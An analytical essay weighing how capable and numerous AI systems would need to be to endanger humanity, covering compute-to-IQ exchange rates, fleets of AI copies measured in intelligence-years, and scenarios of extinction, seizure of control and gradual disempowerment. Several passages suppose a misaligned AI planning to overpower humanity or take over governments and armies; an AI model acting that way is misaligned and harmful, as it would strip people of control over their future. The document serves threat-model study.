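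Elo ratings come closest to measuring whether an AI could defeat humanity, because they estimate a player's chance of beating a particular opponent. If a conflict between humanity and an AI were like a chess match, a 400-point advantage would give the AI a 91% chance of winning. But chess players start with equal forces, and their ratings are based on many games. The best chess program in the world would lose to an average club player if it started with only its king and one pawn. An AI that begins without an army, factories or legal rights might be in a similar position, and there would be no earlier conflicts from which to calculate its rating.

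Elo does correctly capture that only the difference between the two sides matters. In a post on the Cambridge Blog, Hernández-Orallo argues that the danger comes from how unequally intelligence is distributed rather than from how much of it there is. A machine at 500 bits would be more worrying if everyone else's machines were at 160 than if the defenders had machines at 490. So even on a perfect scale, no absolute score can mark the point at which an AI becomes dangerous.

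## How many IQ points more computing power buys

Even if no absolute score marks the point at which an AI becomes dangerous, the rate at which scores rise matters because it determines how soon a large gap could open. In 2026, the LessWrong contributor who asked about IQ 300 and IQ 3000 estimated that each tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training adds about 50 IQ points, which means that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power. On this estimate, IQ 1000 is a very long way off, but the contributor thinks even an IQ of 250 might be enough for a takeover.

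### Matching two sets of curves

As AI improves, its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches full marks. The contributor estimates that models usually take between six months and two years to go from 10% to 90%, with an average of about a year. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so going from 10% to 90% on the average benchmark takes about one tenfold increase. The curves are symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the number of tenfold increases, but lopsided when plotted against compute itself, so the contributor concludes that the logarithm is the natural scale for compute.

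People's chances of answering an IQ question correctly also follow an S-shaped curve, as item response theory describes. By the contributor's estimate, going from 10% to 90% usually takes between 25 and 70 IQ points, and about 50 on average. If a typical curve is one tenfold increase wide for machines and 50 IQ points wide for people, the two widths give an exchange rate:

IQ = 100 + 50 × log₁₀(C / C₁₀₀)

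Here C is effective compute, and C₁₀₀ is the amount that would produce an AI with an IQ of 100. The contributor calls 50 a guess and thinks the true figure could be from 25 to 100. The table shows how many tenfold increases in C it would take to raise an AI from IQ 100 to three higher scores.

| Target IQ | At 25 points each | At 50 points each | At 100 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
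| 1000 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 3000 | 116 | 58 | 29 |

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the number of tenfold increases needed is also the number of years needed. Alexander's fictional AI, which goes from IQ 200 to 800 in one year, would need 12 tenfold increases if each added 50 points. Doubling its IQ to 400 would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and doubling it again to 800 would take another 100 million times as much.

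### The physical ceiling

Eighteen tenfold increases amount to a factor of a billion billion, which the contributor doubts anyone could achieve on Earth. Better processors could supply only about five of these increases before reaching the Landauer limit, the least heat a conventional computer must give off when it erases a bit. Better algorithms might add another five. The remaining eight would have to come from more hardware and electricity, but data centres already use about 1% of the electricity supply, so even two of those eight would require a much larger economy. Finding enough training data would also be a problem. Developers usually get the best results by increasing a model's size and its data together, so 18 tenfold increases in compute would require about nine in data.

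A computer that used the sun's entire output might have 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than all of today's AI chips. At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, that would add 1,250 points. After allowing for better algorithms and other advances, the contributor estimates that the highest possible IQ in the solar system is roughly 2,000.

This ceiling is no more certain than the number of IQ points assumed per step. The same 25 steps add 625 points at 25 points each and 2,500 at 100 points each. Five more steps from algorithms bring the higher total to 3,000. The top of the contributor's own range therefore reaches about IQ 3000, which the contributor thinks may be physically impossible.

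The contributor expects IQs of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development. Scores would be highest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and so produce training data cheaply. A commenter on *The three AI pills*, another LessWrong post, estimates that the largest model of 2031 will have about 300 times the effective compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That is only about two and a half tenfold increases, which would add about 125 points. The estimate includes bigger training runs and one improvement in model design, so the forecast of 300 to 500 depends heavily on other improvements in algorithms.

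### Whether the widths can be compared

One reader objected that the design of the tests produces the shape of the curves. A score that can't go below 0% or above 100% has to flatten at both ends. Researchers also avoid publishing benchmarks that models have already mastered, and choose questions that should stay difficult for a while. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The contributor replied that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only on a logarithmic scale.

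This is some evidence for a logarithmic relationship, but less than it seems. Effective compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so counting tenfold increases is almost the same as counting years. The curves therefore can't show whether compute made the difference or something else that improved over the same years, such as the quality of training data. Effective compute is also partly calculated from performance, because researchers measure how much better an algorithm is by how much extra computing power would have produced the same result.

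We can learn even less about computing power from the human curves. Suppose ten more kilograms of muscle raises a person's chance of lifting a certain crate from 10% to 90%, and doubling the power of a crane's motor does the same for the crane. The added muscle and the stronger motor then have the same effect on the chance of lifting that crate. But we still wouldn't know what makes one person stronger than another, and the two effects might differ for a heavier crate. The width of a human curve likewise shows how sharply IQ separates people who can answer a question from people who can't, but it contains no information about their brains.

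The contributor also notes that a benchmark mixing easy and hard questions has a wider curve than any single question in it. If models typically mastered a single question over half an order of magnitude of computing power (roughly a threefold increase), the same reasoning would give 100 IQ points per tenfold increase instead of 50. A proper experiment would give people and models the same unpublished questions and compare the widths of their curves, but the contributor found nobody who had done this.

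In the comments on *The three AI pills*, the contributor later conceded that the analogy with IQ was unjustified, because most IQ scales are not logarithmic by construction. They still consider a logarithmic model passable within the human range.

Another commenter there objected that the known scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as developers add compute and data, are power laws, not logarithmic ones. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the model's error, and finds that it grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Ten times the compute improves accuracy by 12%, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. The contributor accepts this, but points out that people care about success at tasks, which needn't rise at the same rate as accuracy. Epoch's index, for example, has been rising by about 14 points a year while effective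 compute has grown about tenfold a year, which fits a logarithm well.

### What the measured scores suggest

TrackingAI's results allow a more direct estimate. By the contributor's reading, the best scores on its unpublished puzzles rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, and so 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase in computing power, which is below the contributor's range. At this rate, going from IQ 100 to 1000 would take 45 to 60 tenfold increases.

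The contributor attributes the gap to AI's uneven abilities. A model masters some kinds of puzzle long before others, so its total score climbs slowly even if it masters each kind quickly. This is plausible, but it means the 50 points describe how fast a model masters one kind of puzzle. A scenario about a generally superhuman AI should therefore use the slower figure.

Small models also fit the 50-point rate badly. A reader noted that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. Halving a model's size normally goes with a quarter of the training compute, so at that rate Flash should be at least 30 IQ points behind, and the reader didn't think it was. The contributor replied that TrackingAI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 130 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 at 113. Opus costs 2.5 times as much to use. If it is also 2.5 times as large, the 17-point gap implies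 about 21 points per tenfold increase in training compute, close to the rate from TrackingAI's yearly gains. But developers often make small models by *distillation*, which means training them to imitate a large one. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the small model learns more from each example and its developers can concentrate on the skills their customers want.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, measures ability in standard deviations within a profession instead of IQ points. It estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, along with more copies of the AI and somewhat higher speed. If each standard deviation is worth 15 IQ points, that is 18 points.

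The estimate combines several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and beat it by between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations on college and law school exams. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the last by about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, with roughly ten times the compute for that part of their training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, improved more for a smaller increase in compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best, with less than a threefold increase. Redwood Research suspects, however, that other versions of AlphaGo moved through the human range more slowly.

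Comparisons of human brain sizes give higher rates still. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and, on average, an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in volume is 20 steps of 12%, which gives six standard deviations of IQ. If training data would also have to grow tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold, and the rate falls to three standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Both figures may be too high, because ageing and harmful mutations can shrink a brain and also impair it in other ways.

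tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, makes a similar calculation from the number of neurons in the brain's cortex, which has a standard deviation of up to 17%. Differences in brain volume account for perhaps 5% of the variation in intelligence. To produce all of the variation by themselves, neuron counts would have to vary about 4.5 times as much, with a standard deviation of 76%. The cleverest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, and would then need 5.9 times the average number of neurons. For a language model, that increase in size calls for about 35 times the training compute, or one and a half tenfold increases.

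| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | about 15 |
| TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles | 1.0–1.3 | 15–20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 30–60 |
| Neuron counts | about 4.2 | about 63 |
| Brain volume and IQ | 2–6 | 30–90 |
| Widths of the curves | 1.7–6.7 | 25–100 |

The low figures come from language models, the systems people want to forecast, so they deserve the most weight for the next few years. Redwood Research mostly relies on them too, but expects the returns to move closer to those of the brain once AI is well above the human level. Nobody has evidence about that range. Reaching IQ 1000 would take 60 tenfold increases in computing power if each added 15 points, but ten if each added 90, so the estimates barely constrain the sceptic's timetable.

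### How wide the human range is

People disagreed about how quickly an AI would pass through the human range long before anyone proposed these exchange rates. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein, usually pictured at opposite ends of the intelligence scale, are very close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. He argued that an AI that reached the idiot's level would therefore soon pass Einstein's.

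In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Alexander put invented numbers on both pictures and supposed that AI gains two points a year.

| | Wide human range | Narrow human range |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average person | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |
| Years for AI to go from idiot to Einstein | 70 | 5 |

Alexander favoured the narrow range for evolutionary reasons. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and about five million from chimpanzees to humans. Einstein required no further evolution, only ordinary variation among people.

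This shows that Einstein's brain was built much like everyone else's, but a small difference in construction can make a large difference in performance, as a broken fuel pump does in a car. A better way to find out how long an AI takes to cross the human range is to look at AIs that have crossed it.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than the world champion. Go programs took more than 30 years. Image recognition programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years. The slow progress in games led Alexander to write a second essay, *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017), about why the range of human ability might be wide after all.

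AI can still cross the last part of the range of human ability abruptly. *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that in 1997 the best Go program, given an 11-stone head start, beat an 11-year-old. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

The number of years programs take to go from beginner to champion is also a poor measure of how much computing power they need. If the hardware available to chess programs doubled every two years, it improved more than ten-million-fold over those 49 years, or by over seven tenfold increases. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, beginner and champion would be about 370 points apart. Chess programs are an imperfect test because they used most of this power while playing, not in training, but they are another reason to suspect that 50 is too high.

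At 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the difference between a person with an IQ of 55 and one with an IQ of 145 corresponds to a factor of 63. Yet the number of neurons in people's brains varies by less than a factor of two, according to *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), which considers four explanations for the mismatch. People may be at a point where a slightly better model of the world makes many more tasks possible. The differences between people may be small in absolute terms, and look large only because we test people on tasks where they differ. Harmful mutations may add noise to the brain's signals, which would ruin long chains of reasoning but leave vision mostly intact. Or some people may have better wiring, and so get more out of the same number of neurons.

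The post's author suspects a combination of the first and third. If the first is right, a little more computing power near the human level could make a large difference to what an AI can do. If the third is right, the human range mostly reflects how far different brains fall short of the same design, and we can't infer from it what a larger brain or model would gain. In that case, a person with no harmful mutations might also be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, without having a larger brain. Commenters on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggest the insulation of nerve fibres and general bodily health as other possible causes, and one of tickybob's readers thinks the connections between neurons matter most. All of these would make IQ a poor guide to the amount of computation in a person's brain.

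### The same progress on two scales

In the contributor's formula, gaining fifty IQ points a year is the same as growing tenfold a year, though the first sounds much slower. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives chess as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, which researchers often describe as linear progress. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

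The table below applies this to an AI that follows the 50-point formula while its effective compute grows tenfold a year. It starts with a 10% chance of answering a certain question correctly, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Year | Effective compute | IQ | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 729 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 | 59,049 to 1 |

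A sceptic could cite the third column and an alarmist the fourth, although both columns give the same information about the AI. The contributor correctly remarks that the logarithm makes growth look less impressive, but the choice of column doesn't change what an AI in year 3 can do.

The choice of scale matters more when people extrapolate. Redwood Research considers replacing its 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase with a rule that each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. Redwood thinks this rank rule is probably more accurate around the level of the best humans, where the standard deviation rule predicts faster progress than AI has made in the past. Further up, the rank rule predicts much slower progress than the standard deviation rule. After six tenfold increases from slightly below the best human, the rank rule gives an AI as good as the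 best person on about a million Earths, while the standard deviation rule gives one that would be the best on more than a billion trillion Earths, if the bell curve held that far. Redwood still prefers standard deviations overall, because the best Go programs already seem further ahead of people than the rank rule predicts.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Relabelling it without changing the order can't change which of two AIs is better, or the date an AI passes the best human. Ord adds that taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether there is a mathematical *singularity*, because if the measure would reach infinity by a certain date, its logarithm would too. Taking the logarithm can, however, change whether growth is faster than exponential, because the logarithm may grow only exponentially.

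Ord's rule doesn't work for a scale with a maximum. An AI that fails one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure, and one that fails one in a hundred averages a hundred. If its success rate reached its maximum of 100%, the number of tasks per failure would become infinite. METR's time horizons can similarly become infinite, although the AI might still be worse than people at learning from experience.

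Ord also argues that a singularity is harder to reach than many models imply. AI would improve AI in rounds, each of which takes time. If every round took at least a week, only a limited number could happen before any given date. Each would add a finite amount, so capability could not become infinite on any scale. But he warns that progress could be dangerous without a singularity. If AI researchers made the field move ten times as fast, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. If effective compute grew tenfold for each year of that progress, an AI would gain 500 IQ points in one calendar year at the contributor's rate. Even at 15 points per tenfold increase, it would gain 150, enough to go from average to far beyond the best human.

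## Counting intelligence-years

Nobody knows how much cleverer an AI gets with each tenfold increase in computing power, but a sceptic can still count amounts of thinking, as long as every mind in the count has the same ability. For a fleet of identical copies,

intelligence-years = copies × speed × years

Speed here means speed relative to a human doing the same work. A million copies of an AI, each running at ten times human speed, supply 10 million intelligence-years in one calendar year.

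A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while an AI can work all of them. A copy running nonstop at human speed therefore does more than four person-years of work a year. The calculations below count such a copy as doing only one, so they understate the work a fleet of copies could do by a factor of about four.

### Total work, length of task and calendar time

If a thousand people each spend a year on a separate job, they do 1,000 person-years of work, but no single job takes longer than a year and only one calendar year passes. Arguments about AI often mix up the total amount of work, the length of a single job, and the calendar time that passes.

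METR's time horizon measures the length of single tasks, not the total amount of work. Enough copies of a model that can do tasks that take a person a week, but nothing longer, could still supply a million intelligence-years, as about 50 million separate week-long pieces. These add up to a large project only if somebody can divide the project into such pieces and fit the results together, which may itself take a person much longer than a week.

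Calendar time matters because it determines how long people have to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technological progress to progress at its usual pace with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and closed 97% of a gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. If the copies ran simultaneously without stopping, they took less than four days. But if each human worked 40 hours, the copies did ten times as much work to close about four times as much of the gap. The humans weren't necessarily better per hour, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. A fairer comparison would give the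 two researchers ten weeks, so that they also worked 800 hours.

### How large known projects were

More than half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but many stayed only briefly. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. If the average over its three main years was a little over half of that, the project took roughly 200,000 person-years. Most workers built and ran factories. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, grew from a few hundred people in 1943 to about 2,500 in 1945, and used roughly 3,000 person-years.

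NASA and its contractors employed about 400,000 people at their peak in the mid-1960s. If employment averaged 60% of that peak over the eight years to the first Moon landing, the total was about two million person-years, including NASA's other work. By contrast, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about eight years, working mostly alone.

The last column below shows how long a million copies at ten times human speed would take if the work divided perfectly and consisted only of thinking.

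| Project | Approximate person-years | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 8 | 25 seconds |
| Los Alamos laboratory, 1943–45 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Manhattan Project | 200,000 | 1 week |
| NASA, 1961–69 | 2 million | 10 weeks |
| All the world's researchers for one year | 10 million | 1 year |

The final row uses the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that about ten million people work as researchers. If a sceptic says that a catastrophe needs a million intelligence-years, that is equivalent to half of NASA's work in the 1960s, or about five weeks of the world's research.

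The top row is absurd. A million copies of Wiles could not have finished in 25 seconds, because he had to understand one idea before he could have the next. A single copy at ten times his speed would have needed about ten months, and the other copies might have shortened that by exploring different approaches.

The table also shows only the labour a project took with the methods people used, and a better method can remove nearly all of that labour. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which in some ways would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment.

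### What AI could supply

In September 2026, Anthropic released the largest published count of AI workers inside one developer, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time that August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. (An agent here is a copy of an AI that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools.) If each agent equalled one human researcher, they would supply 30,000 intelligence-years a year, enough for ten Los Alamos laboratories but only about a seventh of the Manhattan Project.

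We don't know that they are equal. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, but does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The agents' speed is also unclear. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If all came from the 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. That doesn't sound superhumanly fast, although one decision may involve writing a page of code.

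Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far larger fleets. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The copies absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold them back. One million copies running at 10 times human speed would supply 10 million genius-years a year, and five million running at 100 times human speed would supply 500 million.

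Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. This speed is easy to count twice, because the 50 million may already include it. If the 50 million are separate minds, each ten times as fast as a human, the country supplies 500 million genius-years a year. If 50 million is the human equivalent of, say, five million fast copies, it supplies 50 million. Both figures exceed the ten million person-years a year that all human researchers supply.

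The largest uncertainty is how fast the supply will grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability has been falling about tenfold a year. They support the second figure with evidence that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell 500-fold in less than three years. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI copies that could be run by 25 a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

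Growth could be slower by the time AI can do everything a researcher does. Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human research effort, and their aggressive scenario has it growing 25-fold a year over the same period. The table applies these rates to a fleet that starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, a figure they give as an example.

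| Requirement in intelligence-years | No growth | Fivefold a year | 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Manhattan Project) | 2 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2 million (NASA, 1961–69) | 20 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 million | 1,000 years | 4.6 years | 2.5 years |

With rapid growth, a requirement 500 times as large takes only about four or five times as long to meet. So the sceptic's case depends much more on whether growth continues than on the size of the requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who published their estimates in March 2025, expect limits on electricity and chips to slow the growth of computing power within about a decade.

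Cost is another way to judge whether a requirement is out of reach. The nine copies of Claude used about $18,000 of computing power in 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year costs $45,000, and a million such years cost $45 billion. The largest technology companies could pay that. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, the same work would cost $450 million two years later.

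### When the work doesn't divide perfectly

Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts, and they have to spend time keeping each other informed. Economists call the resulting loss the "stepping on toes" effect. In a simple model of it, effective effort grows as a power of the number of minds:

years needed = W / (s × N^λ)

W is the work required, measured in years of one mind working alone at human speed. s is the speed of each copy, N is the number of copies, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for dividing work among copies. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If λ is 0.5, effort grows with the square root of the number of copies, so four times as many copies do only twice as much work.

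If work divides perfectly among copies, the fleet of a million copies at ten times human speed would finish a task requiring one million intelligence-years in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If output instead grows with the square root of the number of copies, the million copies do the work of only 1,000 independent minds. At ten times human speed, they complete 10,000 intelligence-years of work each year and need 100 years to finish.

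This result supports the sceptic only if the million years are years of one mind working alone. Estimates based on real projects are in person-years of large teams, whose members also got in each other's way. NASA's two million person-years came from an average of about 240,000 people working for eight years. If λ is 0.5, those people were worth about 490 independent minds, and the whole programme took about 3,900 years of one mind's work, which the fleet would do in under five months.

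| λ | A million years of one mind | NASA's work, 1961–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 5 months | 12 weeks |
| 0.7 | 6 years | 15 weeks |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 20 weeks |

A penalty that multiplies the time in the middle column by 1,000 only doubles the time in the last column. The sceptic can't take a large person-year figure from a human project and also apply the full penalty to the AI fleet, because that counts the penalty twice.

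The formula also implies that making copies faster saves more time than increasing their number by the same factor. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of every copy halves the time needed, but doubling the number of copies cuts it by only 29%. To meet the million-year requirement in one year instead of 100, a developer could make each copy 100 times as fast or run 10,000 times as many copies.

Nobody has measured λ for a group of AI copies. It could be higher than for people, because copies can share memories and don't need to be trained one by one. But identical copies may have the same blind spots and try the same things. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks pointed out that a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. A million copies would form about 500 billion pairs.

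The best current evidence on how extra AI labour affects progress comes from AI research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that they would need to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic has suggested a figure of roughly 40, ten times the productivity gain it observed, which Redwood Research thinks is much too pessimistic. If progress grows as a power of labour, these figures correspond to exponents of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. They describe faster workers, who don't get in each other's way any more than before, so the diminishing returns must come from something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Adding workers without making them faster would probably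 increase progress even less.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

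A doubling is a big change for the world. But Anthropic has far fewer than 30,000 human researchers, so if progress were proportional to labour, adding 30,000 more would much more than double it. The agents may each be worth less than one researcher, the work may be hard to divide among them, or experiments may be the bottleneck. The published findings don't distinguish between these explanations, so 30,000 agents could be supplying far fewer than 30,000 intelligence-years a year.

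### Whether many weaker minds can replace a stronger one

If one attempt at a problem has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A mind that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts raise its overall chance to only one in 10,000.

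*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) showed that a weaker model can make up for lower ability with more attempts. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs when it had one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed in one attempt.

The same result also shows the limit of repeated attempts. After 250 attempts, 44% of the bugs remained unsolved. This means the model had little or no chance on many of them, because a 15.9% chance on each attempt at every bug would have been enough to fix practically all of them.

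Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success. Software comes with automatic tests, so one correct fix among 250 is easy to find. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems, where they chose answers without an automatic check, using methods such as taking the most common one. With more attempts, the models kept producing correct answers to more problems, but the methods for choosing among answers stopped improving after a few hundred. A fleet of AIs that generated a million plans for overpowering humanity would also struggle to pick out one that works, since it couldn't safely test them.

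Large groups of weaker chess players have teamed up against a stronger one. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. Each side had a day per move, and four strong young players recommended moves to the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen played a similar game against more than 143,000 people, and they forced a draw.

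These games suggest that a crowd can play far better than its average member, but they don't show that the crowd's size alone was responsible. In 1999 the voters relied heavily on a few experts, especially the 15-year-old Irina Krush, and some people used chess programs. A thousand beginners without such help would probably vote for beginners' moves, since voting doesn't reveal a combination that none of them can see.

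There may be little reason to replace strong AIs with weak ones, because strong AIs aren't scarce in the way human geniuses are. Only about one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more. The LessWrong contributor who proposed 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in training compute estimates that running a million AI copies at IQ 140 would cost about as much as running three million at IQ 90. A model with ten times the training compute is usually only about three times as large, so it costs about three times as much to run.

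The ratio depends heavily on the exchange rate. If the rate is 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase, as TrackingAI's scores suggest, a million copies at IQ 140 would cost as much as 18 to 46 million at IQ 90. These ratios compare only costs, and they don't show that three million or 46 million weaker copies would get as much done as a million stronger ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If anything similar holds for AI, the cleverer copies are worth 46 times the price for hard research, but not for answering customers' questions. Amodei likewise expects the benefit of extra intelligence to vary by task and field. Once a developer has trained one genius-level model, the number of copies it can run depends on its computing budget, so the rarity of human geniuses doesn't put a requirement of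 a million genius-years out of reach.

### Building the system and using it

A labour requirement can mean the work of building a dangerous AI or the work the AI must then do to overpower humanity. Estimates of the building work alone differ by a factor of about 100,000.

The low estimate is from Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the human brain, thinks that today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that another kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, will. He guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years to turn it into a superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which language models lead to superintelligence. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in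 that scenario.

His main argument is that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. One brain design, with little change since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, was enough for humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He also compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which taught itself board games without human examples. He says that once such a program had reached the level of a skilled human, which took a lot of work, getting it far beyond the best humans took very little more.

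The estimate deliberately leaves out most of the work, including the decades researchers have already spent trying to understand the brain and whatever it takes to get the new kind of AI to do anything impressive. Counting from the start of the field would give a much larger number, even if Byrnes is right about the last step.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that the last step would be so short. Modern language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but developing them took many years of research. The first brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Developers would also combine early versions with language models, making progress more gradual. The commenter seems right that a simple core doesn't imply quick development, since a method can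 be short to describe and still take a long time to find and refine. Byrnes anticipates this objection and argues that something specific would have to slow progress down, and he can't see what. But he offers his figure as a guess, and no such system exists to test it against.

If the building takes millions of person-years, AI companies will do most of it themselves, openly and with as much computing power as they can buy, because they want the result. A misaligned system wouldn't have to do any of it in secret, so a sceptic who counts this work as part of the attacker's task overstates how hard the attack would be.

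The second requirement is the work that remains once the system exists. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence equivalent to a million sped-up and improved copies of John von Neumann, each of which could do months or years of thinking in a calendar day. At one year per day, they would supply a million intelligence-years every day if the work divided perfectly. With the square-root penalty, the same amount of work would take them almost three years.

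## Which abilities and resources a catastrophe would require

How much work a misaligned system would have to do depends on the kind of catastrophe. Killing everyone would take more work than taking control of governments and armies, and people could also lose control of the future without an attack.

### Extinction, seizure of control and gradual loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that anyone arguing that AI could cause human extinction must explain both how a disaster would start and why nobody would stop it, adapt to it or survive it. The second part is hard to explain because people live in scattered places and in very different circumstances. Each step needs its own evidence. Even if we knew that an AI could cause the worst financial crisis in history, for instance, we would know almost nothing about whether it could cause extinction.

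Seizing control takes less than killing everyone, because the attacker doesn't have to reach every person. A few thousand soldiers can carry out a coup in a country of millions if most other people keep going to work. An AI might need people to keep working, since they run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Such a takeover would still be an existential threat if people could never regain control.

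*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a third outcome, which involves no attack. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output pays for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits supplied most government revenue, that reason would largely disappear.

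Competition would drive the change, because companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. The winners could spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the more severe version, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

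This scenario doesn't require any AI to plan it or to be far cleverer than people. AIs only have to do most jobs better or more cheaply than people do. They would do an enormous amount of work, since more than three billion people have jobs, but customers would pay for it and no attack would be needed. The danger could therefore be real even if sceptics are right about how much thinking an attack would take.

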